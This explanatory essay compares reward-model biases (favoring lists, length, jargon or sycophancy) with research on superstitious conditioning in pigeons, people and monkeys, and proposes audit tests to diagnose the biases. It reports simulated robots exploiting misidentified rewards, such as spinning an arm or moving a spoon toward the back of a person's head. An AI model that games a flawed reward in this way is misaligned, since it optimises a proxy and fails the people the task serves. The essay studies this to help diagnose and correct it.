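Raters sometimes have good reason to reward style. Headings help a reader find the right part of a long answer, and extra detail can save a follow-up question. LMSYS treats presentation as part of what people want from a chatbot, not just as noise in the votes. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues sensibly liked longer answers only until repetition became a problem.

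Annotators also differ in the formatting they prefer. In the Community Alignment data, most preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. This preference varied more from person to person than any other they examined. A reward model therefore can't suit all of these annotators by either ignoring lists or always rewarding them.

An audit can reasonably check whether a reward model gives cues such as length, confidence and formatting the same weight as raters who have the time and knowledge to judge the content. That weight need not be zero. If careful raters still prefer lists for a certain kind of request, the reward model should too. Trusting an assertive tone is harder to defend when it makes people miss errors.

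Even a genuine preference can cause problems in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content, so a modest preference for lists can lead it to use them everywhere. In that case the labels may be accurate, and correcting the raters would not solve the problem.

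## Experiments on accidental reward in animals and people

Even if raters judge answers well, a reward model may learn to reward a feature that merely accompanied the good ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1940s by giving animals and people rewards that don't depend on anything they do. They call behavior that grows or persists under such rewards superstitious conditioning. The early explanation was that a reward strengthens whatever came just before it, but later experiments found other causes for much of the behavior.

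### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock brought a food hopper within reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly on how often it occurred. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor. None of these movements had been noticeable before the regular feeding began.

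Skinner argued that a chance pairing of a movement with food can reinforce itself. If a bird happens to be turning when food appears, it turns more often, so it is more likely to be turning when food next appears, which strengthens the habit further. Unrewarded turns weaken the habit, so food has to come often enough to make up for them. Skinner found that 15-second intervals between feedings were very effective for starting a habit and one-minute intervals were much less so.

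A toy calculation shows how the loop works. Suppose a bird has five movements, each with a weight of 1, and performs them in proportion to their weights. Each feeding adds 1 to the weight of the movement in progress. The first feeding raises one movement's share from 20% to 33%. If the second feeding coincides with the same movement, its share rises to 43%; otherwise it falls to 29%. After many feedings the shares settle, and the bird's most frequent movement makes up 46% of the total on average. Which movement that is depends only on chance, so different birds should end up favoring different movements.

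Skinner studied one bird in more detail, feeding it once a minute. Over many hours, a sharp turn of its head grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit faded. When he restarted the food, the hopping returned. He then let the habit fade a second time and restarted the food again, and the bird began walking around the cage and never hopped again. This is good evidence that luck determined which habit the bird picked up, since the bird and the feeding schedule were the same each time.

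But the paper plots only the hopping rate of one bird. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner did not report how many sessions the birds had or how close in time each movement was to the food.

### What pigeons do when food is due

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. An observer pressed buttons to record when each of 16 activities occurred.

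Soon after eating, the birds did things such as circling, flapping their wings or pecking the floor. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one activity and kept it up until the food came. When food came every 12 seconds, all four birds eventually spent this later period pecking the wall that held the feeder.

The way the birds began pecking is an even bigger problem for Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. By his account, the food should have strengthened this habit, but the habit disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked the wall before.

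Staddon and Simmelhag thought the birds pecked because they expected food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal. For the birds, the signal would be the time since the last feeding. Other experiments had already shown that pigeons peck at signals for food without needing to. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before each delivery of grain, and 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials even though pecking had no effect. In a later experiment by Williams and Williams, pigeons kept pecking even when each peck canceled the food.

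Staddon and Simmelhag also suspected that some of Skinner's rituals were activities that occur early in the interval between feedings and tend to be more eye-catching than pecking. That can't explain the hopping bird, which began to hop 10 to 20 seconds after eating and continued until the next feeding. They accept that the Pavlovian account does not cover every case.

### Tests of the coincidence account

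Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), ran nine experiments, most of which delivered food every 15 seconds. In the first, all four birds behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the feeder, then returned to its wall and stayed there until the next feeding. While they waited, they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts, but did not peck it.

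Several of the other experiments changed which movements coincided with food:

- Two birds first learned to peck the wall for food and two learned to turn in circles. Once the food was free, both habits declined rapidly and the usual behavior at the feeder wall took over, although the birds trained to turn still moved around more.
- Four birds went 12 sessions without food until they stood nearly motionless. When the food returned, so did the usual behavior, whereas Skinner's bird had developed a new ritual after its second break.
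- Four new birds lost their food if they went near the feeder. All four began stepping and bobbing there anyway. One of them kept it up, one quickly switched to standing to one side, and the other two shifted over several days, mainly to circling and to bobbing toward the middle of the chamber.

The last experiment shows that rewards had some influence. But if accidental rewards were strong enough to create the behavior, deliberate rewards should have changed it more than they did.

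The scarcity of pecking is also a problem for Staddon and Simmelhag's account. When Timberlake and Lucas ran 50 sessions instead of the usual 20, two of four birds eventually pecked, in about 20% of the observations. One bird of another breed pecked persistently. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's natural food-seeking behavior, and that the surroundings influence which parts. When they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when looking for scattered grain.

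| | Skinner | Staddon and Simmelhag | Timberlake and Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual feeding interval | 15 seconds | 12 seconds, or 8 on average | 15 seconds |
| Sessions per bird with free food | Not reported | 72 to 137 | Usually 20 |
| Main behavior before food | Differed between birds | Pecking the feeder wall | Stepping, bobbing and bumping along the feeder wall |

Skinner stood by his observation. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he says he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that the ritual was always "of unpredictable topography", meaning its form could not be foreseen. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, questions whether the later studies replicated Skinner's, since they concentrated on how birds behave after long training, and rituals might differ at first and become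 more alike later. However, Timberlake and Lucas saw the common pattern within the first two sessions, which leaves little time for such a change. They suspect Skinner noticed the differences between birds and overlooked what they had in common.

### Closeness in time and contingency

Skinner's theory depends on contiguity, which means that the reward comes soon after the act. Contingency means that the act makes the reward more likely. A common measure of it is

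ΔP = P(reward | act) − P(reward | no act).

Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of food in any second when it presses a lever and no chance otherwise, so the difference, ΔP, is 0.05. The experimenter then adds a 5% chance of free food in every second without a press. Food is still as likely to follow each press, but ΔP is now 0. If contiguity were enough, the rat would keep pressing. Observer's *Predictable Peckers*, a letter to a psychology magazine, cites Hammond's 1980 experiment and similar ones as evidence that animals stop responding reliably in this situation.

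In Skinner's experiment ΔP was 0 for every movement, so a bird that measured contingency perfectly would have learned no ritual. A real bird has to estimate ΔP from a small sample. If food follows 2 of its first 4 turns and 2 of 8 other movements, the observed ΔP is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Chance differences like this shrink with experience, so an animal that tracks contingency could pick up a superstition early but should gradually lose it.

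Many experiments have tested whether accidental reward can sustain a behavior by training pigeons to peck a key for food and then giving them the food whether or not they pecked. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reports that pecking usually declined, often to almost nothing.

The best evidence that accidental reward can sustain behavior is a 1970 experiment by Neuringer. Pigeons earned food with their first three pecks at a key, and after that food came regardless of what they did. The free food was enough to keep them pecking. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) cites two later studies in which a few earned rewards also sustained responding.

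This persistence seems to favor contiguity, since a bird that tracks contingency should eventually learn that pecking makes no difference. But the lit key itself may also explain the persistence. Brown and Jenkins found that pigeons readily peck a lit key when food follows the light. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that once a pigeon has learned to peck a lit key, frequent food and an obvious target are enough to keep it pecking. Their own birds, which had learned to peck a bare wall, soon stopped. The three earned rewards may have mattered mainly because they directed a natural food-seeking movement toward the key.

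### Can a pigeon tell what it caused?

An animal might act superstitiously because it can't tell which events it causes. Killeen tested this in 1978 by rewarding pigeons for correctly reporting whether they had turned off a light. A pigeon pecked a lit key until it went dark, sometimes because of a peck and sometimes on its own. Two side keys then lit up. Pecking the right-hand key earned food if the pigeon had turned off the light, and pecking the left-hand key earned food if it hadn't.

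The pigeons chose correctly in 80% to 90% of trials, but they were more likely to answer "I did it" when they had pecked just before the light went out. When Killeen offered more food for correct answers on one key, they chose that key more often. Killeen concluded that superstition comes more from such biases than from an inability to tell what caused what.

The conclusion depends on separating discriminability, here how well the pigeon's answers distinguish the two kinds of event, from bias toward one answer. Gomes-Ng and colleagues measure them with the formulas

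log d = ½ log[(C₁/E₁) × (C₂/E₂)]

log b = ½ log[(C₁/E₁) × (E₂/C₂)],

where C₁ and E₁ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers when the pigeon caused the event, and C₂ and E₂ are the same numbers when it did not. A log d of 0 means that the answers are no better than chance. A positive log b means a leaning toward "I did it". The table shows three invented pigeons, using base-10 logarithms.

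| Pigeon | Answers "I did it" when it did | Answers "I did it" when it didn't | log d | log b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Biased | 90% | 36% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Confused | 64% | 36% | 0.25 | 0 |

The biased and confused pigeons take credit for the same share of events that they did not cause. The biased pigeon distinguishes the two kinds of event as well as the accurate one does, and changing the payoffs could correct its answers. The confused pigeon needs clearer evidence or more training. Someone who counted only false claims could not tell the two apart. (Multiplying log d by 2.3 converts it to the natural log-odds used for discriminability in the RM-Bench table earlier.)

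### Weaker results after food

Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pigeons and three kinds of event: the key going dark, a three-second blackout and three seconds of food. The pigeons were fairly accurate about the key, less accurate about blackouts and close to chance about food. They still judged food poorly after extra training in which only the correct side key was lit.

Superstition experiments use food, so these results seem to undermine Killeen's conclusion. Gomes-Ng and colleagues defend it by noting that confusion alone does not make a pigeon superstitious. A superstitious pigeon should lean toward "I did it", but these pigeons showed no such tendency. All six favored the right-hand key, which meant "I did it" for three of them and "I didn't do it" for the other three.

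The low accuracy also has a simpler explanation. To eat, a pigeon has to turn away from the keys, and by the time it answers it may have forgotten what it did or lost its position in front of the correct key. A bird might therefore detect the cause when the food arrives but be unable to report it three seconds later. Consistent with this, birds were more accurate after blackouts, which lasted just as long but didn't require them to move, although the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well pigeons can tell, when food arrives, whether they caused it.

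### Experiments on people

People develop superstitious habits less consistently than Skinner's pigeons did. In 1987 Ono gave 20 students three levers to operate while points arrived on a timer. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that only three students developed consistent superstitious behavior. They also describe experiments by Rey and colleagues in which some students responded more when rewards came regardless of what they did, but the increases were brief and did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition.

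Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, produced a stronger effect with two buttons. Only one button earned rewards, at irregular times, but most people kept pressing both. The useless presses stopped when the researchers added a delay that prevented a reward from coming immediately after a switch between buttons. This is some of the best evidence that timing matters, since the delay meant that rewards no longer closely followed useless presses. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that people may have pressed the unrewarded button for other reasons, such as its similarity to the rewarded one.

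Theories also disagree about what people do when they have no control. Some predict learned helplessness, in which people discover that nothing works and stop trying, and others predict superstition, in which people keep acting and believe that it helps. *Learned Helplessness and Superstitious Behavior as Opposite Effects of Uncontrollable Reinforcement* (Matute, 1994) compared the two predictions. In later experiments of this kind, people heard an unpleasant noise that stopped regardless of what they did. They behaved superstitiously and felt in control, whether the noise stopped on 75% or 25% of trials.

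People can also overestimate their control without developing a ritual. In *Superstition predicts perception of illusory control*, a light was equally likely to come on whether or not people pressed a button, yet most of them rated the button as moderately effective. The illusion may be stronger when a bad event is rare, because nearly everything a person tries then seems to prevent it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study in which people tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen. Those who saw it every six minutes felt more in control than those who saw it every six seconds, although neither group had any control.

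These judgments could come from poor discriminability or from bias, and *When Is a Causal Illusion an Illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024) tried to separate the two. *Knowing superstitions aren't real doesn't stop us behaving superstitiously* (Gomes-Ng and Cowie, 2024) summarizes the results. In the study, 371 students played a game in which they won or lost either because they had clicked a button or for unrelated reasons. They identified the cause correctly in about 80% of trials. When they were unsure, they tended to say that they had caused the result, especially after a win, a bias that the six pigeons did not show.

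Language makes all of these experiments harder to interpret. A student who gets a point after pressing the left lever twice may form the rule "press left twice" and follow it deliberately. Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that the rule could then be what maintains the behavior, even if a coincidence suggested the rule.

### Monkeys that found an order in random rewards

Prior experience can also lead animals to act as if random rewards had a pattern. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, showed three monkeys pairs of pictures and let them choose one from each pair. Each session used two new sets of five pictures. One set had a hidden order, and choosing the higher-ranked picture always earned a reward. The other had no order, and its rewards were random. Pairs from the two sets were mixed together, and nothing indicated which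 set a pair came from.

The monkeys learned the real order, but they also chose among the random pictures as if those had an order. A monkey that preferred A to B and B to C in training tended to prefer A to C when that pair first appeared.

Accidental rewards could explain this if an early lucky choice made the monkey choose the same picture again. To test this, the researchers used a second schedule in which choosing a picture was less likely to earn a reward if the monkey had chosen it recently. Monkeys with a lasting preference therefore earned less food. They still had consistent preferences, although weaker ones, and in two of the three monkeys these preferences carried over to new pairs.

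Jin and colleagues compared the monkeys with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each choice. The algorithm formed an order when rewards were merely random but not when the schedule discouraged preferences, so the rewards the monkeys received don't fully explain their behavior. The researchers think the monkeys assumed an order existed, which would be reasonable because half of their trials came from a set that had one. A simpler possibility is that the monkeys preferred the look of some pictures, which would also produce a stable ranking.

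### How much accidental reward explains

Evidence about the coincidence account also comes from therapy. Therapists sometimes give attention, snacks or breaks on a timer to people who hurt themselves or behave aggressively. Some of these rewards will follow the problem behavior by chance, and if coincidences were powerful, they would strengthen it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a meta-analysis in which the treatment reduced problem behavior by about 1.6 standard deviations. Therapists have occasionally seen signs of accidental strengthening, but it reversed quickly once they withheld any reward that was due within a few seconds of the behavior. The overall reduction doesn't rule out an effect of coincidence, because free rewards can also reduce the behavior in other ways, such as by leaving the person with less reason to seek attention.

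The dispute did not rule out accidental reward, which is still consistent with the results from Neuringer's pigeons and the two-button experiment. But timing alone explains less than Skinner thought. How pigeons already tend to behave around food explains much of what they do while they wait, and the fact that a reward came right after a behavior is not enough to show that the reward created it.

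Payoffs explain another part, because a superstition can be worth keeping even for someone who doubts it. Suppose a ritual takes 1 unit of effort and the reward is worth 50. If the ritual has a 3% chance of producing the reward, performing it gains 1.5 units on average, more than the effort it takes. Gomes-Ng and Cowie make a similar argument about the students' bias, that taking credit too often helps people avoid missing the cases in which their actions do matter.

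## Telling rater bias from misassigned credit

An audit can establish that a reward model scores answers higher for bold type without showing why. The raters may like bold type. Or they may care only about content, but the better answers in the training data also had more bold type, and the reward model gave the formatting some of the credit. Or bold type may have appeared in more of the winning answers in this dataset by chance. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, collecting more comparisons of the same kind helps only if the problem was chance.

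### Four tests

The table shows what each test should find if only one of the three causes is at work.

| Test | Raters favor the cue | Quality and cue go together | Chance coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show matched pairs to the raters | They prefer the version with the cue | No preference | No preference |
| Retrain on pairs where the cue is equally common in better and worse answers | Cue weight stays at the raters' own level | Falls to about zero | Falls to about zero |
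| Retrain on many more pairs of the same kind | No change | No change | Shrinks toward zero |
| Retrain on several separate samples | Similar in every run | Similar in every run | Differs between runs, even in direction |

Matched pairs show whether raters are biased, and more data shows whether the cue weight is due to chance. If there is only one cause, those two tests are enough. The second test shows how much of the cue weight would remain if the data were balanced. It requires a way to decide which answer is better without using the raters' votes, such as a math problem with a known solution.

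Existing labels can't replace these tests. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a regression on preference data measures association, and that isolating a cue's causal effect requires an intervention or strong assumptions. Writing matched pairs and balancing the data are both interventions.

Quality and a cue can be correlated because of how developers build a dataset. Some take every chosen answer from one language model and every rejected answer from another, so any habit particular to the first model predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length was an easy shortcut in such pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families. Length differed much less in pairs from the Olmo 2 family, but stylistic features such as bold type and hash marks still clearly distinguished chosen from rejected answers. More pairs from the same two models would contain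 the same shortcut, but according to the paper, answers from a wider range of models should weaken it.

### How unbiased raters can produce a cue weight

A small regression shows how this works. Let quality q and the cue c each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. Raters score answers on quality alone. The reward model detects the cue perfectly but has a noisy reading of quality, x = q + e, where the error e has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with q and c. This difference in accuracy is realistic, since asterisks are easier to detect than false dates.

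Least squares finds the weights a and b that bring ax + bc as close as possible to q. The reading has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with quality, and the cue has a covariance of 0.4 with both. The best weights therefore satisfy

2a + 0.4b = 1

0.4a + b = 0.4,

which gives a = 0.46 and b = 0.22. The cue gets nearly half as much weight as the quality reading, although no rater cared about it. Bradley–Terry training fits a logistic curve to pairs instead of a line to scores, but it would divide the credit in about the same proportion.

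The cue gets this weight because it helps predict quality where the reading is wrong. The mean squared error is 0.50 with the reading alone and 0.46 with both the reading and the cue. A test on new pairs from the same source would therefore favor the reward model that uses the cue. But if a policy learns to add the cue to good and bad answers alike, the cue no longer correlates with quality, and the error rises to 0.55, worse than if the reward model had ignored the cue.

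The estimate of b is 0.22 ± 0.14 with 100 answers and 0.22 ± 0.014 with 10,000, so more data doesn't remove the weight. Balanced data removes it, because b is 0 when the correlation is 0. A more accurate measure of quality reduces it, with b falling to 0.09 if the error variance falls to 0.25. Rater bias adds to b, so if the raters themselves gave the cue a weight of 0.20, the fitted weight would be 0.42.

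### Simulated robots with perfect labels

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this kind of failure in simulated robots. They computed the labels from a known true reward, so rater bias was impossible. They trained a reward model for each task on 52,326 pairs of robot movements, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

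| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Policy's success with learned reward | Policy's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the person from the front, so moving the spoon farther back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the backward movement itself, and the policy moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms had scored slightly better in the training data, and the policy learned to spin its arm.

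Another experiment resembles the case of the noisy reading in the regression. When the reward model's inputs included everything that mattered for feeding, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the researchers removed the food's position from those inputs, the reward model put more weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant arm movements, and success fell to 4.0%.

These were small networks controlling simulated robots, so the results don't show how often this happens in reward models for text. But they do show that a reward model can misassign credit even when it is trained on tens of thousands of perfectly labeled pairs and has high accuracy on new ones.

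### Chance and repeated runs

If a cue is unrelated to quality, its correlation with quality in a sample of n pairs is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 pairs and 0.01 for 10,000. Length differs in nearly every pair, so chance is unlikely to explain a large length bias in a dataset of ordinary size.

Rare cues, however, can seem to affect ratings purely by chance. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant phrases each appear in one of the two answers in just 16 pairs. Each phrase has a 3.8% chance of being in the winning answer at least 12 times, so about 38 of them will seem to at least triple the odds of winning.

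Repeated training can expose this kind of coincidence, but only if each run uses different pairs. Retraining on the same pairs with a new random seed leaves the coincidence in place and shows only the effect of randomness in training, such as the order of the examples.

That randomness can be large. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Part of this spread may come from the constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt, so it is better to compare runs by the score gap within matched pairs.

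*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for language models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three random seeds. For some cognitive biases, the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern.

An auditor could divide the training data into five parts, train a reward model on each, and measure the cue weight on the same matched pairs. Similar weights, such as 0.31, 0.28, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.33, would suggest a structural cause, while weights that vary widely and change sign, such as 0.5, −0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, would suggest chance. Each part has a fifth of the data, so chance effects will be about √5, or 2.2, times as large as in the full dataset.

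### Preferences inherited from the base model

A cue weight that appears in every run may also come from the language model the reward model was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than those built on Gemma did, and favored words about relationships, such as "friends", less.

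The researchers then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference between them narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mostly eliminate the difference. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much data.

These preferences concern values, but base models also differ in formatting. When Christian and colleagues compared the Llama and Gemma language models directly, the token Gemma favored most over Llama was the double asterisk that marks bold type, ahead of "Love". They did not test whether reward models inherit this difference.

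Two other studies also suggest this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models do, even when it separated the reward models by training data. Fein and colleagues found little sign of this preference, but they measured closeness to a model's style rather than how reward models ranked its actual answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models from separate pretraining runs agreed less on new answers than those from the same run. Reward models from the same run also tended to share errors, so they overestimated the quality of each other's top-ranked answers.

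Five runs on one base model can therefore all reward a cue that the raters don't favor and that isn't more common in the preferred responses. To check for this, an auditor should also train a different base model on the same pairs. If the weight on the cue changes a lot, at least part of it comes from the base model.

### Comparing raters with the reward model

To find out whether a reward model gives a cue more weight than its raters do, an auditor can have both judge the balanced pairs described earlier for testing raters. Let p be a judge's accuracy when the better answer has the cue and r its accuracy when the worse answer has it. Then

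discriminability = ½ [log(p / (1 − p)) + log(r / (1 − r))]

cue weight = ½ [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(r / (1 − r))].

These formulas for log d and log b are adapted from the ones Gomes-Ng and colleagues used for pigeons. They use natural logarithms and replace the two kinds of event with two kinds of pair. The table gives an invented example.

| Judge | p | r | Discriminability | Cue weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
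| Raters | 80% | 65% | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Reward model | 90% | 50% | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The reward model gives the cue nearly three times as much weight as the raters do (1.10 versus 0.38), even though its overall accuracy is close to theirs (70% versus 72.5%) and it distinguishes better from worse answers about equally well. The raters' own preference accounts for 0.38 of the model's weight. The other 0.72 has another source, such as a correlation in the data, chance or the base model.

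This subtraction can mislead if the raters' figures come from majority votes. If three such raters vote independently on each pair, the majority is right 90% and 72% of the time. The cue weight rises to 0.61 and discriminability to 1.55, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. The ratio of cue weight to discriminability only moves from 0.38 to 0.39, while the reward model's ratio is 1.0. An auditor should therefore use individual votes or compare ratios.

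Comparing win rates on matched pairs can also mislead. Even a small bonus for a cue can make a reward model score the response with the cue higher every time, so that response may win far more often under the model than with raters, even if the model's weight on the cue is correct.

### Five cues compared

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares how people and reward models respond to length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, the researchers made 100 matched pairs with the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four public reward models scored the same pairs.

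The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, which all four reward models had trained on. The last column of the table shows how often the answer with the feature was the chosen one, among pairs in which only one answer had it.

| Cue | Reward models preferred more of it | People preferred more of it | Chosen in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same | 65.5% |
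| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Not reported |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 54.4% |

Across all five cues, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The paper attributes the gap to imbalances in the training data that the reward models exaggerated. But the three cues in the table seem to have different causes.

The reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists from raters. People preferred lists about as much as the reward models did, and the models disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of the list pairs.

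Jargon looks more like misassigned credit. The training labels slightly favored answers with jargon (54.4%), but people strongly preferred plain wording when little else differed. Technical terms may be more common in knowledgeable answers, which would make jargon appear useful in ordinary data. Even so, the reward models were close to neutral about jargon, and their fault was failing to penalize it as people did. The imbalance in the labels could also be chance, since 54.4% is clearly different from 50% only if at least about 500 of the sampled pairs differed in jargon.

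Length is harder to explain. Its correlation with preference was +0.67 for a strong reward model and −0.09 for people. In the training sample, length correlated with the labels about as weakly as in the matched pairs, so a simple imbalance in the labels can't explain the reward models' preference for longer answers. Length might still predict the label once other features are held constant, or the preference might come from the base models or from earlier training. Two of the four reward models belong to the GRM family, which, according to Christian and colleagues, was also trained on a mixture of 632,000 pairs from other sources.

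For vagueness, the reward models preferred the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. The judges here were three of the researchers, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about, which makes this comparison weaker than the others.

The rate of disagreement with human majorities can be misleading, as the sycophancy results show. The reward models preferred the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. Much of this could be noise in the human votes. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people flipping coins would average 75%. The scores were 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, though people could also vote for a tie, which may have lowered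 them. Even an ideal reward model would often disagree with majorities this unstable. Averages over many pairs are more reliable. For length, the human figure of 33.7%, based on 89 usable pairs, has a margin of error of about 10 points, much less than the 26-point gap.

The study also tested three language models as judges. They preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a developer used one of these models to label training data, a reward model that learned to favor agreement would be reproducing a rater bias.

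A more basic limitation is that the people in the study had not labeled the training data, so some of the gap between people and reward models may be a gap between two groups of raters. Even experts can differ widely. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers with the same scoring guide. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers used interviews to trace the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks. Matched pairs are therefore most informative when the original raters judge them.

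### Limits of the comparison with superstition

No experiment described here tested whether reward models learn as superstitious animals do, so the parallels are inferences. The closest parallel is with a coincidence in the training data, where an irrelevant feature happens to accompany reward and a larger sample would show that the two are unrelated.

The parallel is weaker when the cue is correlated with quality. Skinner's pigeons got food regardless of what they did, but preference labels depend on the answer. If answers with bold type win 60% of their comparisons and answers without it win 40%, ΔP for bold type is 0.2, even if adding bold type to an answer would not change its chance of winning. A learner that measured contingency perfectly would still expect more reward after bold type. Its mistake would be to treat a reliable sign of quality as a cause of quality.

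The formulas for discriminability and bias also apply to reward models because they use only right and wrong choices, but the biases may not work the same way as in pigeons. Killeen could shift his pigeons' answers by changing the payoffs, whereas a finished reward model receives no payoffs. The influence of base models loosely resembles the way pigeons' existing food-seeking habits shaped what they did while waiting, but this resemblance isn't evidence that the mechanism is the same.

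Pigeons were more likely to take credit for an event when they had just pecked, but a reward model receives the whole answer together with its label, so no part of the answer is closer in time to the reward. Skinner's proposed feedback loop is also missing, because a reward model that scores bold type higher doesn't add bold type to its own training data. Such a loop becomes possible only once a policy starts writing the answers.

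## Accidental credit when the language model is trained

A policy learns from answers it writes itself. If a useless phrase happens to appear in several high-scoring answers, training can make it more common, so it appears in more high-scoring answers. Skinner proposed a similar explanation for his pigeons' rituals. A phrase could spread this way even with careful raters and a sound reward model. The effect usually stays small because the same phrase also appears in low-scoring answers, but several features of real training runs can keep the errors from canceling.

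### One reward for every token

Suppose a policy answers a geometry question eight times, and an automatic check gives 1 to the four correct answers and 0 to the four wrong ones. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so correct answers get +1 and wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a correct answer opens with "Great question!", the update makes that opening more likely, along with the step that solved the problem.

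PPO can give different credit to different tokens because a second network estimates how well the answer is going at each point, but it still makes many mistakes. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to answer questions with a search tool and used a detector to flag malformed and repeated searches. In one PPO run, 29% of the 63,511 tokens in the flagged passages received positive credit. Some of that is ordinary noise, and the flagged behavior became rarer during training anyway. Reversing the positive credit on those tokens still raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 47.8% to 50.2%. About two thirds of the total gain came from a single set, so the typical gain was smaller.

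### Why accidental credit tends to cancel

Suppose the policy opens with "Great question!" 30% of the time, and the opening has no effect on whether the answer is correct. Each time the policy uses the phrase, the update changes the phrase's log-odds in proportion to 0.7 times the advantage. Each time it leaves the phrase out, the change is −0.3 times the advantage. If answers with and without the phrase have the same average advantage a, the average change is

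0.3 × 0.7a − 0.7 × 0.3a = 0.

A good answer without the phrase therefore counts against the phrase. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the general proof in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so any credit that doesn't depend on which token the policy picks has no effect on average.

A policy is less prone than a reward model to giving accidental credit. A reward model learns from finished answers, in which bold type may accompany quality for reasons that can't be determined from the data. A policy picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, which amounts to a randomized experiment on every phrase. On average, a phrase that doesn't affect the reward earns no credit of its own, even if it often follows good reasoning.

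The cancellation is only approximate in a finite sample. If advantages are +1 and −1, a useless phrase that appears in 100 answers typically ends up with a net credit of about 10, positive or negative, by luck. A phrase that raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 55% would also earn about 10 over 100 answers. After 10,000 answers, the useless phrase typically has a net credit of about 100, positive or negative, while the useful one has earned about 1,000.

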